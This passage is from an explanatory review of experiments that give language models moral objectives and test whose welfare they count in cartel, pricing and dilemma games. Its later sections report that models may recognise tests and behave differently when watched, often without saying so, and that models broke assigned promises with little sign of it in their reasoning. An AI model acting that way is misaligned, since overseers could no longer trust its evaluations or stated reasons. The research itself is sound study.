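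Both versions then played six dilemmas, 50 times each:

| Model | Cooperates when moving first | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before this training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Selfish version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kantian version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The Kantian version cooperated about as often as the original GPT-4o, but its choices depended more on the payoffs. In one of the dilemmas, two cooperators earned 45 each, while a lone defector earned 90 and the partner 10, so the pair earned 100 in total if exactly one defected and 90 if both cooperated. The Kantian version answered cooperation with cooperation only 32% of the time in this game, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. When Lu and colleagues left out cues about the agent's identity, the Kantian version always defected when moving first and always cooperated after a defection,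 so two copies playing this way would earn the higher total.

This follows from the formula. Each player is equally likely to move first or second, so if both use the same strategy, each can expect half of the pair's total payoff. The moral part of the score is therefore half of the two players' combined welfare, and it leaves out the third party's.

### What the formula predicts for a cartel

In the running example, keeping the agreement lowers a player's own payoff by 1, but each player earns 2 more if both keep it than if both break it. With κ = 0.5, keeping it is therefore better by 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The calculation does not include the harm, h, so a Kantian of this kind keeps the agreement however much the outsider loses.

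The same reasoning applies to prices. If a seller imagines its rival copying whatever price it sets, the best price is the cartel price, because that earns the two of them the most. In the logit market described earlier, two sellers with the same κ settle in a single round at the price p for which

4(p − 1) × [1 − (1 + κ)q] = 1,

where q is the share of potential customers who buy from each seller. The table gives the solutions, along with the prices that would result if the moral part of the score were half of everyone's total, including the customers' surplus.

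| Whose payoffs the moral part includes | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sellers' | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| The sellers' and the customers' | 1.47 | 1.44 | 1.00 |

Lu and colleagues defined the moral payoff as what a player gets when "both players" adopt its strategy, so the first row applies. Their Kantian sellers should charge about 1.71, well above the competitive price of 1.47. A seller would charge the cartel price only if it gave its own profit no separate weight.

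### The prices the models set

Lu and colleagues tested this with the two prompts that Fish and colleagues had used. They call the prompt that warns against undermining profitability "collusive" and the one that mentions undercutting "competitive", although neither tells the sellers to collude. Neither prompt mentions Kant or morality, so any moral concern had to come from the training. Pairs of sellers played three runs of 300 rounds with each prompt. These are their average prices over the last 20 rounds:

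| Seller | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, facing a copy | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Selfish version, facing a copy | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Kantian version, facing a copy | 1.639 | 1.436 |
| Selfish version, facing the Kantian | 1.656 | 1.483 |
| Kantian version, facing the selfish | 1.683 | 1.490 |

When each model faced a copy of itself, the Kantian sellers charged the least with both prompts. With the competitive prompt, they charged less than the competitive price of 1.473.

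The result for the collusive prompt is less surprising given the Kantian version's actual κ, which Lu and colleagues estimate at about 0.41 from its choices in the games. That κ implies a price of about 1.66, and the sellers charged 1.64. The selfish sellers, however, charged much more than predicted for a single round, perhaps to avoid a price war in repeated play.

The formula cannot explain why Kantian sellers would charge 1.436, which is less than selfish sellers who expect the same of their rivals would charge. Any concern for what two sellers earn by acting alike should raise a seller's price, because their joint profit rises with price up to 1.92.

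### Why the Kantian sellers may have charged less

Lu and colleagues suggest that the low price fits a Kantian preference for outcomes that could be universalised. That explanation works only if the model took customers into account as well as sellers, which it was never trained to do. It could still have done so, since GPT-4o's training data presumably included a good deal about Kant, and the training examples included an instruction to give weight to "the right thing to do". Including customers in the formula also gives almost exactly the right price, 1.44.

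But the same model charged 1.64 with the collusive prompt, which fits a formula that leaves customers out. Neither prompt mentions customers' welfare, so it is unclear why their welfare would affect the model's price in one case and not the other. The match at 1.44 may well be a coincidence.

The training may also have lowered prices for reasons unrelated to morality. With either prompt, the selfish version also charged less than the original GPT-4o, and its price cut was more than half as large as the Kantian version's. Training a model on 400 small dilemmas might change how it searches for a good price.

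Other models have priced below the competitive level without any moral training. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, gave the same two prompts to DeepSeek-V3.1. With the competitive prompt, its average price was below the competitive level, and only 29% of its 21 runs ended above that level. The small model that Tran and Yu trained for profit against its own copies still added only half a unit to its cost when they multiplied all prices by ten. It therefore charged about 10.5 where the competitive price was 14.7, which could be mistaken for generosity.

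Lu and colleagues also report that the Kantian sellers rarely changed their price after settling on one. If the competitive prompt led them to try low prices early, they may have kept those prices. Such stable prices would also make the last 20 rounds of a run nearly worthless as separate observations, so only three runs would support the difference of 0.037 from the competitive price.

When a Kantian seller faced a selfish one, it charged slightly more, as the formula predicts, but the gap was much smaller than predicted. For a single round, the formula gives prices of about 1.69 for the Kantian seller and 1.57 for the selfish one, a gap of about 0.12. The actual gap was less than 0.03 with either prompt. The wording of the prompt affected prices more than the moral training did. Switching prompts changed the price charged by a pair of Kantian sellers by 0.20, whereas Kantian and selfish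 pairs differed by at most 0.09.

Habit and chance seem at least as likely to explain the low price as concern for customers. A company that wanted a pricing agent to avoid collusion would be unwise to rely on this kind of training, because a model that followed the formula more closely would charge customers more.

### Rewarding a rule or a sum

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, with rewards instead of worked examples. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every payoff is 1 lower than in the running example. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the partner gets 0. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model would not just repeat what it had read about the game.

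| Type of training | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | the model's own points |
| Rule-based | −3 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | the model's points plus the partner's |
| Selfish with a rule | the model's own points, minus 3 for breaking the rule |

The model received a penalty of 6 for any answer that was not one of the two moves. Tennant and colleagues trained each type five times, either against tit for tat or against another model that was also learning.

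Against tit for tat, the selfish model learned to defect and the utilitarian model learned to cooperate. The rule-based model almost never defected against a partner who had just cooperated. It also came to cooperate more generally, although defecting against a partner who had just defected would have earned it the same reward. The model trained on both its own points and the rule cooperated about half the time overall, but it also avoided breaking the rule.

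Tennant and colleagues' selfish model defected even against a partner that punishes defection, while Tran and Yu's models, trained for profit against tit for tat, learned to keep prices high. This is probably because Tran and Yu also gave each move credit for later profits, whereas Tennant and colleagues rewarded only the points from the current round.

Tennant and colleagues call their rule deontological, but it differs from the promise-keeping norm. It applies even if nobody has promised anything, and it stops applying once the partner defects. It also does not cover harm to other people, so in a collusion game, a model that followed it would never break the agreement with a partner who had kept it in the previous round, however large h was.

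To find out what the models had learned, Tennant and colleagues gave them other games with new names for the moves. In one, two players who both "cooperate" get 1 point each, two who both "defect" get 4 each, and players who choose differently get nothing. The partner chose at random, so defecting would have earned the pair 4 points on average and cooperating only 1. The utilitarian model still cooperated almost every time. It seems to have learned to cooperate regardless of the pair's total score.

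Some models had also learned to choose moves by name. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model appeared very moral because it kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperating.

### What the reward leaves open

Even if the utilitarian training had worked perfectly and the model had learned to maximise a sum of payoffs, we would not know whose payoffs the sum included. The table compares the training reward with the total payoff for the two players and an outsider, who starts with 6 and loses 3 each time a player cooperates.

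| Outcome | Reward in training | Everyone's total with the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 6 |
| One cooperates | 4 | 7 |
| Neither cooperates | 2 | 8 |

A model that had learned to maximise the two players' combined welfare would cooperate in the new game, while one that had learned to maximise the combined welfare of all three parties would defect. Training included no outsider, so the two totals were the same and the reward could not favour either model. Which total a model learned to maximise would depend on its tendencies before training or on chance.

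Lu and colleagues tried to distinguish objectives that lead to the same move. They chose 320 of their 400 examples so that the best strategy for the version they were training differed from the best strategy for other types, such as a pure altruist or a player who dislikes unequal payoffs. But all of these types care only about the two players. The same method could distinguish concern for the two players' welfare from concern for everyone's if the examples included an outsider.

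Another test of the models involved bystanders. In one question, a car must either hit a barrier and kill its passenger or drive on and kill ten pedestrians. All three models, including the one trained on a selfish objective, answered that hitting the barrier was the moral choice in every one of 200 sessions, even when the model was the passenger. These answers probably reflect GPT-4o's earlier training, since a selfish objective would favour saving the passenger.

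In another question, the models rated how likely they were to buy a car that would save the most lives, on a scale from 0 to 100. The Kantian version's average rating was 66 with a family member in the car and 67 with a coworker. GPT-4o's ratings were 66 and 71, so the Kantian training seems to have added little concern for pedestrians. The selfish version's ratings were 20 and 88. These questions also involved no agreement and put no partner's profit at stake, so they are weak evidence of how a model would treat a cartel's customers.

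A later paper, *MoralReason* (2025), moves further from games and trains models to reason in utilitarian, deontological and other ethical traditions. It criticises both groups for staying within specific games and for training models on the answer rather than the reasoning. The second criticism applies more to Tennant and colleagues, whose model only had to name a move, than to Lu and colleagues, whose examples spelled out each calculation.

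No study seems to have trained a model on a stated moral objective, or tested one trained that way, in a game that states what an outsider would lose. Lu and colleagues' market comes closest because higher prices hurt its customers, but the prompts do not tell the sellers how much the customers lose.

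## Designing a test of whose welfare a model counts

To find out whose welfare a model counts, an experimenter needs to tell it what the outsider loses and use enough versions of the game to separate motives that lead to the same move. In the running example, a player keeps the agreement when 3a + c exceeds 1 + b·h, where a and b are the weights on the partner's and the outsider's payoffs, c is the value of a promise, and h is the harm to the outsider. The experimenter can vary the harm, the partner's gain and whether the players make a promise, and see when the player stops keeping the agreement.

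### Six games and five kinds of player

In the first five games below, keeping an agreement lowers the player's payoff by 1, whatever the partner does. Where nobody has promised anything, "keep" means making the cooperative move. In the solo choice, the player has no partner and can either take 1, which makes the outsider lose 3, or leave it. The instructions state whether an agreement is lawful.

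| Game | Selfish | Insider-only | All-party | Promise-keeping | Law-abiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dilemma: partner gains 3, no outsider, no promise | break | keep | keep | break | break |
| Small harm: partner gains 3, outsider loses 1, lawful promise | break | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Large harm: partner gains 3, outsider loses 3, lawful promise | break | keep | break | keep | keep |
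| Unlawful agreement: partner gains 3, outsider loses 1, unlawful promise | break | keep | keep | keep | break |
| Outsider benefits: partner gains 0.5, outsider gains 3, no promise | break | break | keep | break | break |
| Solo choice: player can take 1, outsider then loses 3 | take | take | leave | take | take |

Rules about promises or laws give no guidance in some of these games. In those games, the table assumes that the promise-keeping and law-abiding players act selfishly. The law-abiding player keeps lawful agreements because courts enforce most of them.

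All five columns differ, but some pairs differ in only one row. The insider-only player and the promise-keeper differ only in the plain dilemma, and the promise-keeper differs from the law-abiding player only in the unlawful agreement. One careless answer could therefore put a model in the wrong column.

Only the all-party player keeps when the harm is small and breaks when it is large, so it could be identified even without the last two games. But breaking at the large harm also earns the player more, whereas helping the outsider in the last two games costs the player 1. A player who takes the money in the solo choice weights the outsider's payoff less than a third as much as its own.

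### Working out the weights

Most players have mixed motives, so the experimenter needs to run each kind of game with many different payoffs to find where the player's choice changes. *Coopshift* varies the payoffs to the player and the partner, combining three costs to the cooperator with four benefit-to-cost ratios, but its game has no outsider.

Suppose a model gives these invented answers in four series of games. Keeping costs it 1 in the first three.

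| Series | Invented answers | At the switching point |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the partner's gain, with no outsider and no promise | breaks at 1.8, keeps at 2.2 | 2a = 1 |
| Raise the harm, with a partner's gain of 3 and no promise | keeps at 1.5, breaks at 2.5 | 3a = 1 + 2b |
| Raise the harm, with a partner's gain of 3 and a promise | keeps at 4.5, breaks at 5.5 | 3a + c = 1 + 5b |
| Raise the harm in the solo choice, where the player can take 1 | takes at 3.5, leaves at 4.5 | 1 = 4b |

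The equations use the midpoint of each pair of answers. The partner series gives a = ½. The second equation then becomes 1.5 = 1 + 2b, so b = ¼. The third becomes 1.5 + c = 2.25, so c = 0.75. Three equations are enough to find the three unknowns, so the solo choice, which also gives b = ¼, is a check on the formula. This model values a dollar for its partner at 50 cents and a dollar for the outsider at 25 cents, and it would give up 75 cents to keep its word.

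The answers give only a range for each switching point, so the weights are uncertain. The partner series puts a between 0.45 and 0.56. With a in that range, the harm series without a promise puts b between about 0.15 and 0.44. The solo choice narrows b to between 0.22 and 0.29, because its equation does not contain a.

The experimenter can't find c without the promise series, and also needs either the partner series or the solo choice. The two harm series alone can't distinguish the weights above from a = 1, b = 1 and c = 3, because both sets fit equally well. A player with the second set gives everyone's payoff equal weight, and in the solo choice would leave the money whenever the outsider stood to lose more than 1.

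Another mistake would be to include a promise in every game and always set the partner's gain at 3. The weights a and c would then appear only in the sum 3a + c, which is 2.25 here, so the test couldn't distinguish a player with a = 0.75 that doesn't care about promises (c = 0) from one with c = 2.25 that doesn't care about its partner (a = 0).

If a player never switches, the test gives only a limit on b. For example, if the player keeps even at a harm of 100, with a = 1 and no promise, then b is at most 0.02. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *What Do LLMs Want?* when they asked open-weight models to divide a pot of money. Google's Gemma 3 offered the other player nothing every time, so the researchers could not estimate its aversion to unequal outcomes.

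Two more series would test assumptions in the formula. The first raises the outsider's gain from keeping. With a partner's gain of 0.5, the invented model should start to keep when the outsider gains 3. If it starts only when the outsider gains 7.5, it gives the outsider's gains a weight of only 0.1, compared with 0.25 for the outsider's losses.

The other experiment varies how much the player must give up to cooperate, with and without a promise. When there is no outsider, the invented model should give up as much as 1.5 to cooperate without a promise and 2.25 with one. When cooperation does a harm of 2 to an outsider, these limits should fall to 1 and 1.75. If both are 1 instead, the promise no longer raises the limit because keeping it hurts someone, as philosophers who think immoral promises are void would expect. This experiment would be cheap to run on a model.

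### When the same question gets different answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may keep in some runs and break in others. A common way to allow for this is to let the chance of keeping rise smoothly with the case for it:

chance of keeping = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/λ)), where s = 3a + c − 1 − b·h.

At the switching point, s is zero and the model keeps half the time. A larger λ makes its choices noisier. With the invented weights, no promise and λ = 0.5, the model keeps 73% of the time when the harm is 0, 50% when it is 2, 27% when it is 4 and 12% when it is 6.

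*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this kind of formula describes exactly how a model picks a single word. The model gives every possible word a score, and the differences between scores determine the odds of picking each one. Researchers can read the scores directly in open-weight models, but with other models they have to ask the same question many times and estimate the odds from the answers.

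With a hundred answers at one level of harm, the margin of error near the switching point is about 10 percentage points. For the invented model, that means an error of about 0.8 in the harm at which it switches. Recording only the majority answer would hide the difference between a model that keeps 60% of the time and one that always keeps.

Some answers may have nothing to do with the payoffs. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate a model's preferences together with how often it picks a move at random and how strongly it tends to repeat its last move. Otherwise, a low contribution in a repeated game could look like indifference to the partner when the model had failed to think ahead.

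### What estimates exist so far

Abels and colleagues come closest to measuring several of these weights at once. They had three open-weight models play three kinds of game with a scripted partner, whose strategy was described in the prompt. In one kind, contributing cost the model money, benefited the partner, and either helped or damaged the environment, depending on the version. The damaging version is a collusion game with the environment as the outsider.

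The models also answered fifteen sets of one-off choices, such as how to divide money between themselves and someone else. Their answers implied that they valued the other person's money about as much as their own (a close to 1). In the games, when they had no instruction about what to value, a was close to 0. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games, and close to 0 in many cases. Poor planning cannot explain the whole gap, because it persisted in final rounds, when there were no later rounds to plan for.

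In the test above, the solo choice resembles their one-off choices and the other series resemble their games, so the two estimates of b may disagree. Averaging them would hide the most interesting possible result, that the model protects an outsider when nothing else is at stake but not when it also has a partner and a payoff at stake.

Cook and colleagues estimated a different kind of preference, a dislike of unequal shares. Most of their models offered close to half the pot and disliked inequality more than people usually do in similar experiments. Abels and colleagues, using other models, found almost no such dislike. An experimenter can distinguish this dislike from the keeping rule by varying how much the outsider starts with. The starting amount does not affect what anyone gains or loses, so a player who follows the keeping rule should ignore it. A player who dislikes inequality will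 be more willing to take from an outsider who starts with 20 than from one who starts with 2.

### Ruling out other explanations

Each game should last one round, in a new conversation, and the instructions should say that the players will never meet again. A selfish player then has no reason to cooperate. The partner's move should be scripted, and the instructions should state what it was. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that models made generous offers in a bargaining game, but that they reasoned about the risk that the other side would refuse. A model that already knows its partner's move doesn't have to consider that risk. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives another reason to script the partner, since every model then faces exactly the same behaviour.

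It is worth running each game twice, once with a partner who has kept the agreement and once with a partner who has broken it. The formula gives the same answer in both cases, so a player whose choice changes with the partner's move cares about something the formula leaves out, such as returning a favour. The description of the partner should stay the same in both runs, since *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that signs of similarity between two models can make them cooperate.

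The order in which a test lists the options can affect a model's choices. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and other games. Listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points and another's by 40. Buchanan and Foster found that an option's position changes how strongly a model prefers it but seldom changes which option it prefers, except when the two are nearly equal. Most comparisons in a test that looks for switching points are between nearly equal options, so the test needs to use both orders equally often.

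The moves should also have meaningless labels that change from one run to the next, because loaded names can affect how a model plays. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated nearly 100% of the time when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but renaming them "Circle" and "Square" produced a noisy mixture. "Keep" and "break" are loaded words as well.

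One way to check comprehension is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, what each party receives after each pair of moves. But a model may recite the payoffs correctly without using them when it plays. A better check is a game in which everyone benefits if the model keeps the agreement. A model that often breaks the agreement in this game is not responding to the payoffs, at least not in any way the welfare weights can describe.

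A test can use neutral wording to show how a model treats gains and losses, or market wording to show how it treats a price-fixing agreement. Both are useful, provided the goal stays the same when the wording changes. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two Gemini agents decide how much of two products to make. With a prompt about efficiency, each agent took over one product after two rounds. With a prompt about dominating the market, the agents had only partly specialised after five. Jain and Kiran attribute the difference to language, but the experiment was very small, and the second prompt also changed the goal by telling each firm to outperform the other.

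If a model switches at a lower level of harm in the market version, it may be responding to customers' welfare or to competition law. Stating that price agreements are legal in this market helps separate these explanations, but a model that has learned to avoid anything resembling a cartel may still refuse.

Bin Tareaf's results suggest that no single wording is enough. Presenting the same information differently, such as in a table instead of a sentence, made a clear difference in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content of the prompt made a difference in 56 of 111. Asking one model to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points, so estimated weights apply to a model with a particular reasoning setting. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also compares moralised and risk-based descriptions of the same dilemma, and argues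 that researchers should check such variations before making general claims.

The scale of the payoffs is also worth varying. Without a promise, multiplying every payoff by ten should not change how models play, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that it does.

### Changing who the outsider is

A model may have a different b for each kind of outsider. To test this, the experimenter can keep the payoffs fixed and make the outsider a group of customers, a rival firm, another AI system or the model's own user. A low b for a rival firm and a high one for customers would suggest that the model treats harming competitors as acceptable. A high b for everyone would suggest a more general concern for outsiders.

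Models seem to distinguish between beneficiaries. *Social Priors* (2026) reports which tasks a model prefers depending on who benefits. Helping the user scored 1.57 higher than helping a third party, on a scale where equal scores mean even odds, so the model would choose the user's task about 83% of the time if everything else were equal. It would choose the user's task over one that benefited the model itself about 94% of the time. These were choices between tasks, not payoffs, but they suggest that a model would protect a customer more if the customer were also the user.

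If a model protected its user from a harmful agreement, the result would be hard to interpret, because serving the user is the model's job. The model may also just dislike that kind of agreement, such as a cartel. *Value Leakage* (2026) found a similar ambiguity in models that recommended activities to a user. They could have been following their own preferences or their view of what was good for the user, because the two were strongly correlated, though their own preferences usually fitted the recommendations better. A better test would use an agreement the model has no objection to, such as a lawful discount scheme that leaves its user worse off.

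When the outsider is another AI, its identity matters. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models helped with experiments on other models. Claude acted to protect the other models 56% of the time, while Gemini showed almost no regard for them. Only Claude favoured models from its own family. But protective action does not always come from concern for welfare. When the experiment involved lying to a model about donating money on its behalf, GPT built an honest alternative 94% of the time, often because it thought the dishonest version would give invalid results.

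### Models that recognise the test

A payoff table with an invented bystander looks like a test, so a model may decide, as in the vending-machine simulations, that no customer is real and ignore the harm. That would make its estimated b too low. Or it might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, which would make the estimate too high.

Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested will not catch most cases in which it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all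 six models studied, a simple classifier could use the model's internal state to separate test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

An experimenter can embed the game in a more realistic task, such as answering a supplier's email, and compare the switching points. If they match, that would be reassuring, though a model may recognize both versions as tests. The experimenter can also use real money, for instance by donating to charity whatever the outsider keeps, but this removes the problem only if the model believes the donation will happen.

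A model's familiarity with famous games may also distort a test. Cook and colleagues used the dictator game, in which the other player cannot hurt the proposer by rejecting an offer. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified a 40% offer by noting that people commonly accept such offers. Gemma 3 justified offering almost nothing by assuming that the other player would prefer something to nothing. Both explanations apply to the ultimatum game, a better-known relative in which a rejection leaves both players with nothing, so the generous model and the selfish one may both have been responding to the wrong game.

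When Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade, offers moved towards zero. The disguise may have stopped the models from recalling the literature, but it also replaced a person waiting for a share with an institutional buyer, and most people would not feel they owed such a buyer anything. A disguise for the collusion game therefore has to preserve who gets hurt as well as the numbers.

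Bin Tareaf tested twelve models on a version of the ultimatum game that kept the familiar story but changed the payoffs. A player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so anyone seeking the most points should have rejected every offer below 40. Only one model set its threshold correctly. Another always accepted 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40, which could look like generosity towards the proposer but may only mean that it ignored the new rule. The collusion game also needs some versions that keep the familiar story but change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong.

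### Promises, reasons and orders

To measure the value of a promise, the experimenter first has to create one. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models announced their moves and then chose. The same model ranged from perfect honesty to almost complete dishonesty depending on the game, and models differed in whether they treated announcements as binding or as mere talk. So a value of c measured in one game may be a poor guide to its value in another, and a model with a low c may never have understood its announcement as a promise.

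*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told nine models what they had supposedly announced. Every model therefore had the same promises to break, and the models broke 56.6% of them on average. But Christoph Vanberg's participants cared about their own promises and hardly at all about promises someone else had made, so a test that assigns promises may understate c. Letting the model decide whether to promise avoids this problem but excludes models that refuse, which may be the ones that take promises most seriously. The best test would include both versions and report the refusals.

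The models exploited 73% of their opportunities to gain by breaking a promise without hurting the group, and 38% of their opportunities to gain in ways that hurt the group. The lower rate could reflect concern for others, but it could also reflect differences in the rules, because the two kinds of opportunity came from different games. Varying the harm, h, within a single game would show whether harm lowers the rate.

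When most models broke a promise, their reasoning usually showed little or no sign that they were breaking it. So if a model's stated reason for breaking the agreement is to protect customers, the experimenter should remove the customers and check whether the model still breaks the agreement.

The prompt also told every model to maximise its final payout, so a model that broke a promise may have been following instructions. Instructions can change the estimated weights almost completely. Abels and colleagues told some models to care only about themselves and others to care only about the other player's money. On a scale from 0 (entirely selfish) to 1 (entirely altruistic), estimates based on the models' choices in the games averaged 0.05 for the first group and 0.93 for the second.

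Experimenters can use instructions to plant known weights in a model, then check whether the test recovers them. Because instructions can change the weights, those measured under a profit instruction reflect the instruction as much as the model. Each series should therefore run with no stated goal, with an instruction to maximise profit, and with an instruction to consider everyone affected. If b, the weight on outsiders' welfare, is high without a goal and falls to zero under the profit instruction, the model has some concern for outsiders but sets it aside when told to maximise profit.

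A prompt gives the model a role even when it sets no goal. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving away about 1% of the pot when it advised a player, but gave about 44% when the prompt asked it to be that player in the same situation. An adviser may think it has no right to be generous with a client's money. The instructions should therefore specify who receives the model's own payoff. If the money goes to a client, the weight of 1 measures loyalty to the client, and a model that looks selfish may be acting out of duty.

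### From small games to long tasks

If a model passes all the checks, and the weights estimated from some of the games predict its choices in games the experimenter held back, then the weights summarize well how that model chooses in games of this kind. Abels and colleagues found that a model fitted to one of their games generally predicted choices in another at least as well as assuming that the player followed its instructions perfectly. But all of those games were short and had partners who followed a known script.

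A model's choices between outcomes may not affect what it does in its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Rankings based on some of these choices predicted 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays and other texts for a competition in which the winner's sponsor would fund one of these outcomes. Judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers told the models directly to make an effort, judges preferred the resulting text 77% of the time.

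A model that protects customers in a payoff table may not work any harder for them when it runs a shop for a month. It might still refuse to harm them. The models wrote noticeably worse texts when the sponsor's cause was harmful.

Tasks with many steps also leave more room for errors. Cook and colleagues had models look for work in a simulated labour market, and nearly all the models sometimes made the mistake of accepting a permanent wage below their unemployment benefit. In a long pricing task, a similar mistake could look like generosity to customers.

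A pricing decision can test whether the weights carry over. In the market with identical goods, a selfish player who breaks the agreement charges 5.99 when its partner charges 6. The invented model, with b = ¼, should charge about 5.43. If it charges 5.99 instead, the concern for outsiders it showed in the small games has not carried over to even one pricing decision, and there would be little reason to expect that concern to affect its prices over a year.
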